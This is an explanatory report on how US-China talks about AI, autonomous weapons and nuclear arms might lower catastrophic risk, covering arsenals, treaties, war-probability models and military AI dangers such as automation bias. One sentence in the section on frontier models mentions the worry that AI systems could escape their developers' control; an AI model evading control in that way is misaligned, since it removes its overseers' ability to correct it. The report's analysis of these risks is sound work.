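# Preventing great-power war to lower catastrophic risk: US-China dialogue on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

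## The two powers, their weapons and the kinds of talks between them

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and military budgets, and both have nuclear weapons. Some researchers, philanthropic funders and officials believe that talks between the two countries on artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons can lower the risk of a global catastrophe. Russia is also relevant because it has the largest nuclear arsenal. All three are great powers, meaning states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals.

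The argument for talks is that they make each government less likely to misread the other and ease the rivalry between them. This would make war and the reckless development of new arms less likely, and so lower catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage. The most extreme form of catastrophic risk is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

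In *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours makes the case for the later links to people choosing a career. It also describes dangers that rivalry can create without direct war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their rivalry drove the world's stock of nuclear warheads from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention against them. 80,000 Hours therefore treats international tension as a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of several catastrophes without being one itself.

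*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, gives the fullest account of how the first link works. Founders Pledge advises donors and has supported several US-China dialogues, so it has a stake in whether they work. In its account, what experts hear in a meeting reaches analysts in their own government, who compare it with satellite images and other intelligence. The analysts may then revise their view of what the rival can do or intends to do, and policy may change as a result. Founders Pledge explains how dialogues can work but states that it is not making a definitive case that they do. The chain can break at any link. Analysts may learn something that leaders ignore, and leaders may understand each other well but still want incompatible things.

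Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. China claims the self-governing island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether American forces would defend it. A Chinese blockade or landing could therefore lead to direct combat between the two militaries, with neither side sure how far the other would go.

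A war over Taiwan could start with a decision in Beijing, or it could grow out of a collision or a false alarm. The second path is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident, error or misreading without either side intending it. This nearly happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. According to 80,000 Hours, Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect him, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to ask President Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation. The pilot turned back before the fighters met.

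### Warheads and treaties

The latest comparable figures, for January 2026, come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage that a state could still use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

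| | Deployed | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | about 34 | 620 | none listed | 620 |

All of these figures are estimates, and the Chinese one is less certain than it looks. China has never published the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon puts it at more than 600 warheads, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the forces they can observe reach that total only if they assign up to 160 warheads to newly built missile silos. The Pentagon also expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but American agencies have overestimated the growth of China's arsenal before. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have over 460 warheads by 2020, and in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low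 200s.

Satellite images show three large new silo fields in China, so nobody seriously doubts that its nuclear arsenal is growing. But even 1,000 warheads would equal only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile, as SIPRI points out in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

No treaty now limits the size of any of these three arsenals. The last one that did, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those for long-range missiles and bombers), 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The two countries had last been without such a cap in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The Aftermath*.

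The treaty was breaking down well before it expired. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and Russia stopped sending the data that the treaty required. The United States then stopped sending its own. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a new and "modernized" treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

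According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States was reluctant because it did not want to restrict its own forces while China was building up, and it would accept new limits only if China joined. China declines, saying its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Neither side has announced what it will do without the limits. Both countries have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded every launcher to the maximum. Its analysts think this is highly unlikely and expect smaller additions over several years.

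The United States and Russia still have their 1971 agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and each runs a nuclear risk reduction centre that exchanges messages with its counterpart around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used this link to reassure the Kremlin that the heightened readiness of US forces was not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes these centres in *From declaration to feasibility* and finds barely any comparable agreements between the United States and China.

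The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the United States, China and Russia to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race, but it doesn't limit how many nuclear weapons each may have. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin set no such limits when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma may partly explain why three governments that all say a nuclear war cannot be won keep adding to their forces. One state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees those steps as preparation for attack and responds in kind, and the first state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, even if neither has hostile intent.

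The current nuclear build-up fits the pattern fairly well. Semafor, summarising an essay by the nuclear expert Tong Zhao, reports that China expanded its arsenal largely because Beijing believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness. SIPRI notes that advocates of a larger arsenal in the United States cite China's new deployments as the reason to put more warheads on American missiles.

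Zhao also attributes to Beijing a broader aim than protecting itself, which is to undermine American confidence in US dominance. Credible reassurance might slow a build-up driven by fear, but if a government wants to change the balance of power, there is no misunderstanding for talks to clear up.

In a Cold War case described by Founders Pledge, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, but Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues took continued defensive research at the American laboratory at Fort Detrick as a sign of hidden offensive work. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented it, and is right to be tentative, because the programme also offered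 military advantages that visits to Fort Detrick would not have removed.

### Command systems, weapons and AI models

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or prevent nuclear use. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, ground stations warn commanders, and the commanders brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. There is little time for these steps. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has traditionally stored its warheads away from its missiles, though Kristensen and Korda think it may now deploy a few dozen. China is also developing its own early-warning system.

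The same chapter finds that machine learning already contributes to many nuclear command systems, for example by predicting when equipment will fail. The chapter assumes that AI mainly does support work of this kind and stays out of targeting, crisis advice and the authority to launch. It has to assume this because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. States may well face pressure to use AI for more than support, since a computer that sorts warning data faster would give a leader more minutes to think.

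An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead that has been in service for decades. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar emissions, and dives into the radar it finds. China bought Harpys in the 1990s. Governments disagree about exactly which weapons count as autonomous, and much of the diplomacy on the subject has focused on that dispute.

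Most military AI does not fire weapons. It searches images and intercepted signals (intelligence analysis), picks out things an officer might want to strike (targeting), or suggests courses of action to a commander (decision support). The US military's Maven Smart System does some of each. It combines satellite pictures, drone footage and other data on one screen, marks possible targets, and helps officers match a target with a weapon. A human still decides whether to strike, but a definition of autonomous weapons does not settle how much that person checks before approving.

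The term "AI" covers not only military systems but also frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Private companies build most of them, largely for civilian customers, and the same model can write a contract, find a flaw in software or explain a laboratory method. While the fear about military AI is that a machine will make an error or act too fast in a crisis, people worry that terrorists will use frontier models to make a pathogen, that systems will escape their developers' control, and that each side will neglect safety to avoid falling behind the other.

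Talks between the United States and China have covered both military AI and frontier models. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi addressed military AI when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, deal with frontier models. An agreement on one kind of AI leaves the other largely unaddressed, so a claim that "AI talks" succeeded or failed is unclear unless it specifies which kind was discussed.

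The two do overlap, which makes diplomacy harder. Armed forces can adapt a general-purpose model to military work. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful; Founders Pledge gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival could therefore mistake a government's safety programme for an attempt to get ahead, much as Soviet officials mistook biodefence for preparation to attack. Inspectors would also have less to look at, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, although the large data centres that frontier models need do leave visible traces.

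### Official talks, unofficial talks and small agreements

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, such as the first round of arms control consultations between American and Chinese officials in November 2023. Official talks can bind a government, but a government can also suspend them to show displeasure. China suspended its strategic stability talks with the United States in 2024, in response to American arms sales to Taiwan and new trade restrictions.

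Track 2 talks are between experts without an official mandate, often former officials or retired officers, who usually brief their governments afterwards. The American institute Pacific Forum and a Chinese partner have run such a dialogue on nuclear weapons. Chinese delegates there assured the Americans that China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to a Reuters report cited by Founders Pledge. Such assurances are not binding, and their value depends on how close the speaker is to the leadership and whether other evidence supports them.

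Track 1.5 talks bring together unofficial experts and serving officials, who take part informally. They can be hard to distinguish from Track 2 talks. Founders Pledge, for example, classes a US-China dialogue on AI and biological risks as Track 2 but describes one participant as an official. That participant told the news site DefenseScoop that the other side surely had someone there to collect information. The participant did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to get through and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster.

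Talks on any of these tracks may lead to a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes a rival's actions easier to read. One example is advance notice of a missile test, which keeps other governments from mistaking the launch for an attack. In September 2024 China notified the United States, France and some other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island, but it did not notify its neighbours Japan and the Philippines. Kristensen and colleagues found the notice surprising. China notified the United States again before a submarine-launched test into the Pacific in 2026. Russia has standing agreements with both the United States and China to exchange such notices. China and the United States have no such agreement with each other, and the European Council on Foreign Relations reports that Beijing has rebuffed calls to commit to any new one.

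## The argument that preventing great-power war lowers catastrophic risk

A war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and it is also a risk factor for other catastrophes. To put a size on a risk factor, a researcher can compare the existential risk humanity faces now with the risk it would face if the factor were as low as it could go:

*contribution of the factor = existential risk at today's level of the factor − existential risk with the factor at its minimum*

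The answer comes out in percentage points, so it allows a comparison between war and direct risks such as pandemics.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord made a rough guess that great-power war accounted for about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. *A critique of The Precipice* notes that the book also discusses security factors, which lower existential risk indirectly. A hotline or a dialogue between rivals would be a security factor if it worked.

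The argument depends heavily on what "minimum" means. Two great powers might never fight and still distrust each other, hide their weapons programmes and refuse to cooperate on pandemics. Talks that prevented a war but left the rivalry unchanged would remove only part of the risk.

### How likely a war is

Great-power wars have broken out about twice per century over the last 500 years. If that rate still holds, the chance of one starting in any year is 2%, and the chance of at least one in the next 80 years is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on great-power conflict, starts from this calculation but calls it a very simple model.

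The count comes largely from the political scientist Jack Levy, whose "general wars" involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. A month of fighting at sea between American and Chinese forces would not qualify. Levy found ten general wars in five centuries. The average across seven studies that he later reviewed is 1.5 per century, which would lower the chance of at least one in 80 years to about 70%.

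There has been no war on this scale since 1945. If the risk were a constant 2% a year, the chance of a gap this long would be about 20%, so the long peace is a little surprising but compatible with that. By some definitions the peace began only in 1953, when Chinese and American soldiers stopped fighting each other in Korea.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the risk may really have fallen, but some of them explain little about the United States and China. Democracies almost never fight each other, but China isn't a democracy and neither was the Soviet Union, so this can't be why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. Trade makes war more expensive. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that the growth of US-China trade had cut the chance of conflict between the two countries by 27%. That reduction is useful but too small to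 explain 80 years of peace, and world trade was also at a record high just before the First World War. International institutions give governments more chances to bargain, but Russett and Oneal found that they had a smaller effect than trade.

Nuclear deterrence is a better candidate, since the United States and the Soviet Union each had good reason to think that a war would destroy them. But deterrence doesn't make war impossible. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

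The political scientist John Mueller doubts that such changes in circumstances made wars between states rare. He thinks the cause was a change in attitudes to war, first in Europe after two world wars and then in most other places. He wrote this before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller, another political scientist, tested whether war had declined and was not convinced that it had. He looked at pairs of states that could plausibly fight each other and counted how often they exchanged fire. By this measure the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century.

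However, his data come from Correlates of War, a standard academic database that lists only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European. Europe was unusually peaceful at that time, so a global count might show a decline that his count misses.

Clare keeps both hypotheses and weighs them. Under the first, the risk of a great-power war is still 2% a year. Under the second, it fell by 80% after 1945, to 0.4% a year. Before accounting for the long peace, he gives the first hypothesis a weight of 65% and the second 35%. The chance of 77 years without such a war is 21% under the first and 73% under the second, so the peace is evidence for the second, and the weights reverse to 35% and 65%. Over the next 77 years, the chance of war is 79% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, which gives a weighted average of 45%.

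The starting weights are a matter of judgement, but they affect the result less than one might expect. Clare gets 55% if he starts with 80% on constant risk, and 35% if he starts with 40%. The assumed size of the fall in risk matters at least as much. If the risk had fallen by 95% after 1945 instead of 80%, the same calculation would give about 29%.

Clare has published several other estimates, and they are easy to confuse because they cover different periods and different kinds of war.

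| Estimate | Period | What counts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2022 | to 2100 | a serious, direct conflict between great powers | about 35% |
| Clare, revised calculation | to 2100 | a major great-power war | 45% |
| The same calculation | to 2050 | a major great-power war | 22% |
| 80,000 Hours profile | to 2050 | at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with the US, China, Russia or India on each side | about 30% |

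The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The profile describes the revised calculation as the chance of a conflict like a third world war. If that is right, about three in four great-power wars before 2050 would become world wars, but the profile also predicts that the next great-power war will cause fewer than a million casualties. It seems safer to read the 45% and 22% as rough figures for great-power wars in general.

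Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions and gives more weight to those with better records, have made similar estimates. In September 2026, about 3,300 of them put the chance at 22% on the question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* To count, the war must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's economic output or over half its population. The estimate was 20% in March 2023, 31% in December 2024 and 25% in June 2026.

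Forecasts for particular pairs of countries have also changed. In June 2023 the forecasters gave a 20% chance of a war between the United States and Russia before 2050 with at least 1,000 battle deaths. By October 2025 they had halved that to 10% on the Metaculus question *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021). They gave a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, but that forecast is also from June 2023 and is now old.

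All of these estimates are uncertain. 80,000 Hours points out that very little is known about how accurate long-range forecasts are, even those of people with excellent short-range records. Still, the estimates use different methods, and none gives a negligible chance of war. Anyone who rejects the argument at this step has to believe that the long peace reflects a very large and lasting change.

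### Which wars talks could prevent

Most wars begin because a leader decides to fight, and 80,000 Hours expects that the next great-power war would too. The economist Christopher Blattman gives five reasons why leaders choose something so destructive when a bargain would usually leave both sides better off. Leaders may not suffer the damage themselves (unchecked interests), or they may want glory or revenge (intangible incentives). They may not know how strong the rival is, because each side has reason to bluff (uncertainty), or they may misjudge it (misperception). Finally, the two sides may be able to agree today, but one of them is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to respect the deal later (a commitment problem).

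Dialogue can help most with misperception. It may also reduce uncertainty, but only partly, because a state that hides its strength to bargain better won't reveal it in talks.

According to the profile, a commitment problem lies at the core of US-China relations because China's economy has been growing faster than America's. Advanced AI could make this worse, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might prefer to act before that happened. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a dominant one and found that 12 ended in war. Most other studies find a weaker link, and the result depends on what counts as a challenge. The two countries would need an agreement that the stronger side would find hard to break. Better understanding won't solve the commitment problem, because both sides may see the shift in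 power clearly.

Taiwan adds intangible incentives to fight. Many people in China see it as a matter of territorial integrity and past injustice, while for the United States the stakes include its reputation for defending its partners. Talks are unlikely to change these stakes.

So talks could remove only part of the risk of war, and nobody has measured how large that part is. They could probably do most to prevent an accidental war, because neither government would want to fight one.

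### How large a war could become

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. The Correlates of War dataset lists 95 wars between states since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average is 334,000, mainly because of the few largest wars. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, almost 17 million of them soldiers. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve.

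A future war might kill a much larger share of people than the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population. The conquests of Genghis Khan may have killed 9.5% over two decades, and perhaps a quarter of all Paraguayans died in the Paraguayan War of 1864–70.

Many researchers describe the heavy tail with a power law, in which the probability of a war falls by a fixed factor each time its size is multiplied by a given amount. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated that this decline is slow, with wars becoming about three times less likely for each tenfold increase in deaths.

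Braumoeller fitted a power law to the Correlates of War data and extrapolated it to the largest possible wars. He estimates that a war that has already started has about a 1 in 200 chance of killing 30 million soldiers, roughly twice the number who died in the Second World War, and at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Richardson's rule shows roughly how the second estimate follows from the first. Eight billion is about 270 times 30 million, and the rule makes a war of that size about 14 times less likely, or around 1 in 2,900.

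A new war has started about every two years. Fifty wars in a century, each with a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, add up to a 1.5% chance of human extinction.

Clare, like most people, doesn't take this number at face value. An extinction-level war would have to be over 100 times as deadly as any war in the data. In 2009, the statisticians Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found that several other curves fit the same wars about as well as the power law, and most of these give far lower odds of a war that size. A power law as flat as Braumoeller's also implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because the number of people is finite. The real curve must therefore bend downwards somewhere, but the data cannot show where.

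There are also practical reasons to expect it to bend. Leaders would have strong incentives to stop before everyone was dead, armies would run out of supplies, and killing everyone would require reaching people on remote islands who had no part in the war. Braumoeller's model leaves out these constraints. It also ignores who is fighting, so a conflict between Belize and Guatemala has the same chance of escalating as one between China and India.

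Some errors instead understate the risk. Many of the wars in the data were fought with horses and cannons, which could not have killed everyone however long the fighting lasted. Nuclear or biological weapons would remove some of those limits. Braumoeller also counts only soldiers' deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, a war with about 4 billion battle deaths would kill everyone.

80,000 Hours concludes that 1.5% is too high and puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025% to 1%. The profile uses a different method for the low end. It starts with an estimate that nuclear weapons carry a 0.01% existential risk over the next 100 years, and assigns half of that to escalation in a major war. It then assumes that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and unknown future weapons each add the same 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%. There is no evidence that these risks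 are equal, so the total is best read as a placeholder. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, reviewed Clare's earlier estimate of about 1% before 2100 and arrived at 0.1%, because they thought it would be very hard to kill everyone in a war.

These disputes matter much less for catastrophic risk more broadly. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe by any definition, and we can take that risk seriously without extrapolating a curve to extinction. The profile suggests that a war killing between 80 million and 800 million people is two to ten times as likely as one killing between 800 million and 8 billion. On Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021), the median forecast in July 2025 was 4.65%, or around 370 million people at today's population, and the upper quartile was 38.5%. Only 26 people had made a forecast, but the gap between the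 median and the upper quartile again shows the heavy tail.

### How war or rivalry could lead to an existential catastrophe

Clare has also worked forward from the possible causes, tracing several pathways from great-power rivalry to an existential catastrophe.

The first does not require a war, because governments whose relations are tense cooperate less on dangers they share. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest at American actions over Taiwan. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, its delegates reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, according to 80,000 Hours. It is hard to say how much this changed the risk of catastrophe. Clare was so unsure that he left lost cooperation out of his numerical model. The model is therefore less useful for judging dialogues, since cooperation is one of the things they are supposed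 to improve.

A second pathway is nuclear war. Explosions and burning cities would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear war would probably threaten humanity as a whole only if the fires also sent up enough smoke to block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. This is known as nuclear winter, and even a severe one would probably leave survivors. Luisa Rodriguez estimated that an American-Russian nuclear exchange would have about an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. The underlying climate research is disputed, and Clare lowers the estimate to about 5%.

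Ord likewise wrote that he knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with existing arsenals would cause extinction. But in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years after the book, he said that nuclear risk had gone up. He had written in the book that a great-power war seemed almost unthinkable in the 2020s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers closer to fighting than he had anticipated, and he expected arsenals to grow once New START ran out. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear risk, after providing about 45% of all grants in the field.

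Third, the winner of a war might impose its rule on the whole world and keep it forever. Surveillance technology could let a dictatorship find every opponent, and AI might let it avoid the succession crises that have weakened past dictatorships. Clare estimates a 1% chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a great-power war, and a 1% chance that such a takeover would be permanent. Together, these estimates imply that a great-power war would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent global totalitarianism.

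Fourth, a war might leave humanity too weak to survive a second disaster, such as a pandemic. Clare also puts this chance at around 1 in 10,000. He relies on Rodriguez's finding that even 800,000 survivors would be very unlikely to die out, as long as they lived in many separate groups. Her analysis covers only fairly direct routes to extinction, not whether the survivors would rebuild a society as good as the one they lost, or whether postwar disorder would lead governments to handle a dangerous new technology badly.

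The last pathway, new weapons, has the largest effect in the model. These might be engineered pathogens, military AI or something no one has thought of yet. Rivalry pushes governments to develop them, and war makes their use more likely. Mistaken beliefs can add to the pressure to develop them. Early in the Cold War, American analysts wrongly thought the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger than their own and growing faster, which helped drive the arms race. The weapons can also do harm in peacetime. Soviet laboratories accidentally released biological agents that killed dozens of people.

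Clare breaks this pathway into three steps and gives a range for each. He thinks the chance that transformative new weapons appear this century is above 50%. He estimates the chance that someone deploys them at 5% to 30% without a great-power war and 30% to 70% with one. If someone does deploy them, he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one. The table shows the calculation with one illustrative value for each step.

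| Step | Without war | With war |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative new weapons appear | 50% | 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 15% | 50% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 3% | 5% |
| Risk (the three multiplied together) | 0.225% | 1.25% |

Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 35%. The overall risk from new weapons is then 0.35 × 1.25% + 0.65 × 0.225%, or about 0.58%. If diplomacy halved the chance of war to 17.5%, the risk would fall to about 0.40%, a reduction of 0.18 percentage points. If it eliminated the chance of war, the reduction would be 0.36 points. Those 0.36 points are the contribution of great-power war as the formula at the start defines it, about a fifth of Ord's figure.

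Other values within Clare's ranges give very different answers. Halving the chance of war removes only about 0.013 percentage points of risk if every deployment and catastrophe estimate is at the bottom of its range, and about 1.1 points, nearly 90 times as much, if every estimate is at the top. More than 99% of the risk in his model comes from weapons that do not exist yet, so his own result, a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe due to great-power war before 2100, rests almost entirely on guesses about them. He observed that his total agreed nicely with Ord's, but this is weak support because he had read Ord's book and both numbers are guesses.

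Clare acknowledges these weaknesses and reports that several academics he consulted strongly disliked the model. They said it lacked feedback, for instance when a new weapon raises tension and the tension speeds up work on the next weapon. The table has the same flaw, since it uses 50% for the first step in both columns, although a world heading for war would presumably build more weapons. A world that barely avoids war might also be almost as dangerous as one that fights.

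The model can still be used to estimate roughly how much talks might help. Expert dialogue would probably have only a small effect on the chance of war. If a programme of talks reduced that chance by one-hundredth, from 35% to 34.65%, it would lower existential risk by about 1 in 28,000, using the values in the table. Whether that is a lot depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. The talks would also lower the chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions of people alive today, a benefit that doesn't depend on guesses about future weapons.

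### When less tension or fewer weapons could backfire

Lower tension might not always lower risk. Frightened governments build defences as well as weapons, and some of those defences also help against accidents and natural disasters. A state that fears a biological attack, for example, may stockpile vaccines or learn to detect new diseases early. Rivals are also less likely to copy each other's policies, so they may be less likely to make the same mistake at once. Clare mentions both possibilities but is unsure how much they matter. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt that frightened states mostly build defences.

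Nuclear weapons may have deterred a third world war, but they would make one far worse if it happened. In a simple model from 80,000 Hours, nuclear weapons make a great-power war *x* times as deadly and *y* times less likely. They reduce expected deaths if *x* is smaller than *y* and increase them if *x* is larger. Clare thinks both could be around ten, in which case the two effects would roughly cancel out.

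Cutting arsenals can therefore conflict with preventing war. A treaty that removed most warheads would make the worst war less deadly, but it might also make leaders more willing to fight. Which goal matters more may also depend on the type of catastrophe. Ten wars that each kill 10 million people are as bad as one that kills 100 million when measured by expected deaths, but not when measured by existential risk. Only the most extreme wars threaten humanity's future, so someone who mainly fears extinction should worry more about very large arsenals than a comparison of expected deaths suggests.

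A concession that avoids a war does not always make the world safer. Clare gives the example of the 1930s, when Britain and the United States could have armed faster against Nazi Germany. That might have raised the chance of war, but it would also have made Hitler less likely to win one, so the effect of military spending on humanity's future can be ambiguous. If a government cuts its forces to calm a rival and war comes anyway, the aggressor is more likely to win and shape what follows. This danger is tiny in Clare's model because he thinks the victor is very unlikely to rule the world permanently. People who consider permanent rule more likely, perhaps because they expect AI to make dictatorships much more stable, have more reason to worry about who would win.

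The objection applies mainly to concessions and unilateral disarmament. A hotline or a notice of a missile test barely changes the balance of power. The same is true of much of what experts discuss in unofficial talks, although an aggressor could use talks to gain time or learn about its rival's plans.

Even a well-informed adviser may not know which policy would reduce the danger. Scholars of international relations still disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether economic ties make states more peaceful, so 80,000 Hours recommends improving decisions case by case rather than campaigning for a fixed set of policies.

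### Whether war is too hard to prevent

Even if preventing a great-power war would greatly lower catastrophic risk, working on it might be a poor use of time and money if nobody can do much about it. Governments already have strong reasons to avoid such a war. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people in the US government, think tanks and universities work on the issues in its profile, and the worldwide total could be two or three times that. Its earlier estimate for existential risks from AI was about 400, which must be well out of date. With so many people already involved in preventing war, an additional person or donor is less likely to find something important that everyone else has missed.

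The profile's guess is that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Someone worried about engineered pandemics could instead work on better disease detection or laboratory rules, which would help whether or not relations between the US and China improved.

The reply is that a lower chance of war reduces several risks at once. The profile lists five: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. If all five mattered equally, working on war would be ten times as hard as working on a single risk but would have five times the benefit, so it would still be about half as effective. The profile similarly advises people to choose a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective working on war, and warns that the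 calculation is very rough.

In Clare's own model, nearly all the danger comes from new weapons, while conventional war, nuclear war and the aftermath add almost nothing. If that is right, preventing war is mainly an indirect way of making new technology safer, and it has to compete with direct work on AI and biological weapons. It does have one advantage over direct work, which is that better relations between the powers might make them less likely to build or use weapons that nobody can write safety rules for yet because nobody has imagined them.

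The "ten times harder" figure also lumps together very different activities. Ending the rivalry over Taiwan may be close to impossible for outsiders, while helping two militaries agree on how to handle calls in a crisis is a much smaller task. Unofficial dialogues are also cheap compared with almost anything armed forces do. The 80,000 Hours profile itself suggests that parts of the problem are more neglected and easier to make progress on than great-power diplomacy as a whole. It lists crisis hotlines, unofficial dialogues and expertise on AI policy in US-China relations among the most promising.

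## How military AI could start or widen a war

Military AI could contribute to a war by speeding up attacks, misidentifying targets, or making a government fear that it will soon be unable to defend itself. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice and how language models behave in simulated crises, but the argument that AI might expose hidden nuclear forces rests mostly on reasoning.

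### Less time to decide

AI can greatly shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how Maven, the American targeting software, has done this. A team of 20 using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior American commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and it helped the United States strike thousands of targets in a short period.

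This speed can make a crisis more dangerous. A commander who knows the enemy can find and hit his ships within minutes has a reason to fire first, or to let junior officers and machines fire without asking him. The enemy then has the same reason to cut its own checks on firing. Eventually a government might learn of a clash only after its forces have responded.

The effect on nuclear decisions is less clear. Faster analysis of a warning could give a leader more time to think, but not if commanders use the saved minutes to act sooner. In conventional targeting, armed forces want AI so that they can act sooner.

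### Trusting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It could start a war if software mistook a fishing boat for an attacker, a busy operator trusted the software and fired, and the other side fired back. People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject correct advice from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) measured automation bias by asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft on a screen were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice,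 compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people trust AI more than they should. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others.

Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. If officers behave the same way, they will rely on the machine most when they are least able to check its answers.

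In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the survey group. The two groups were about equally likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right.

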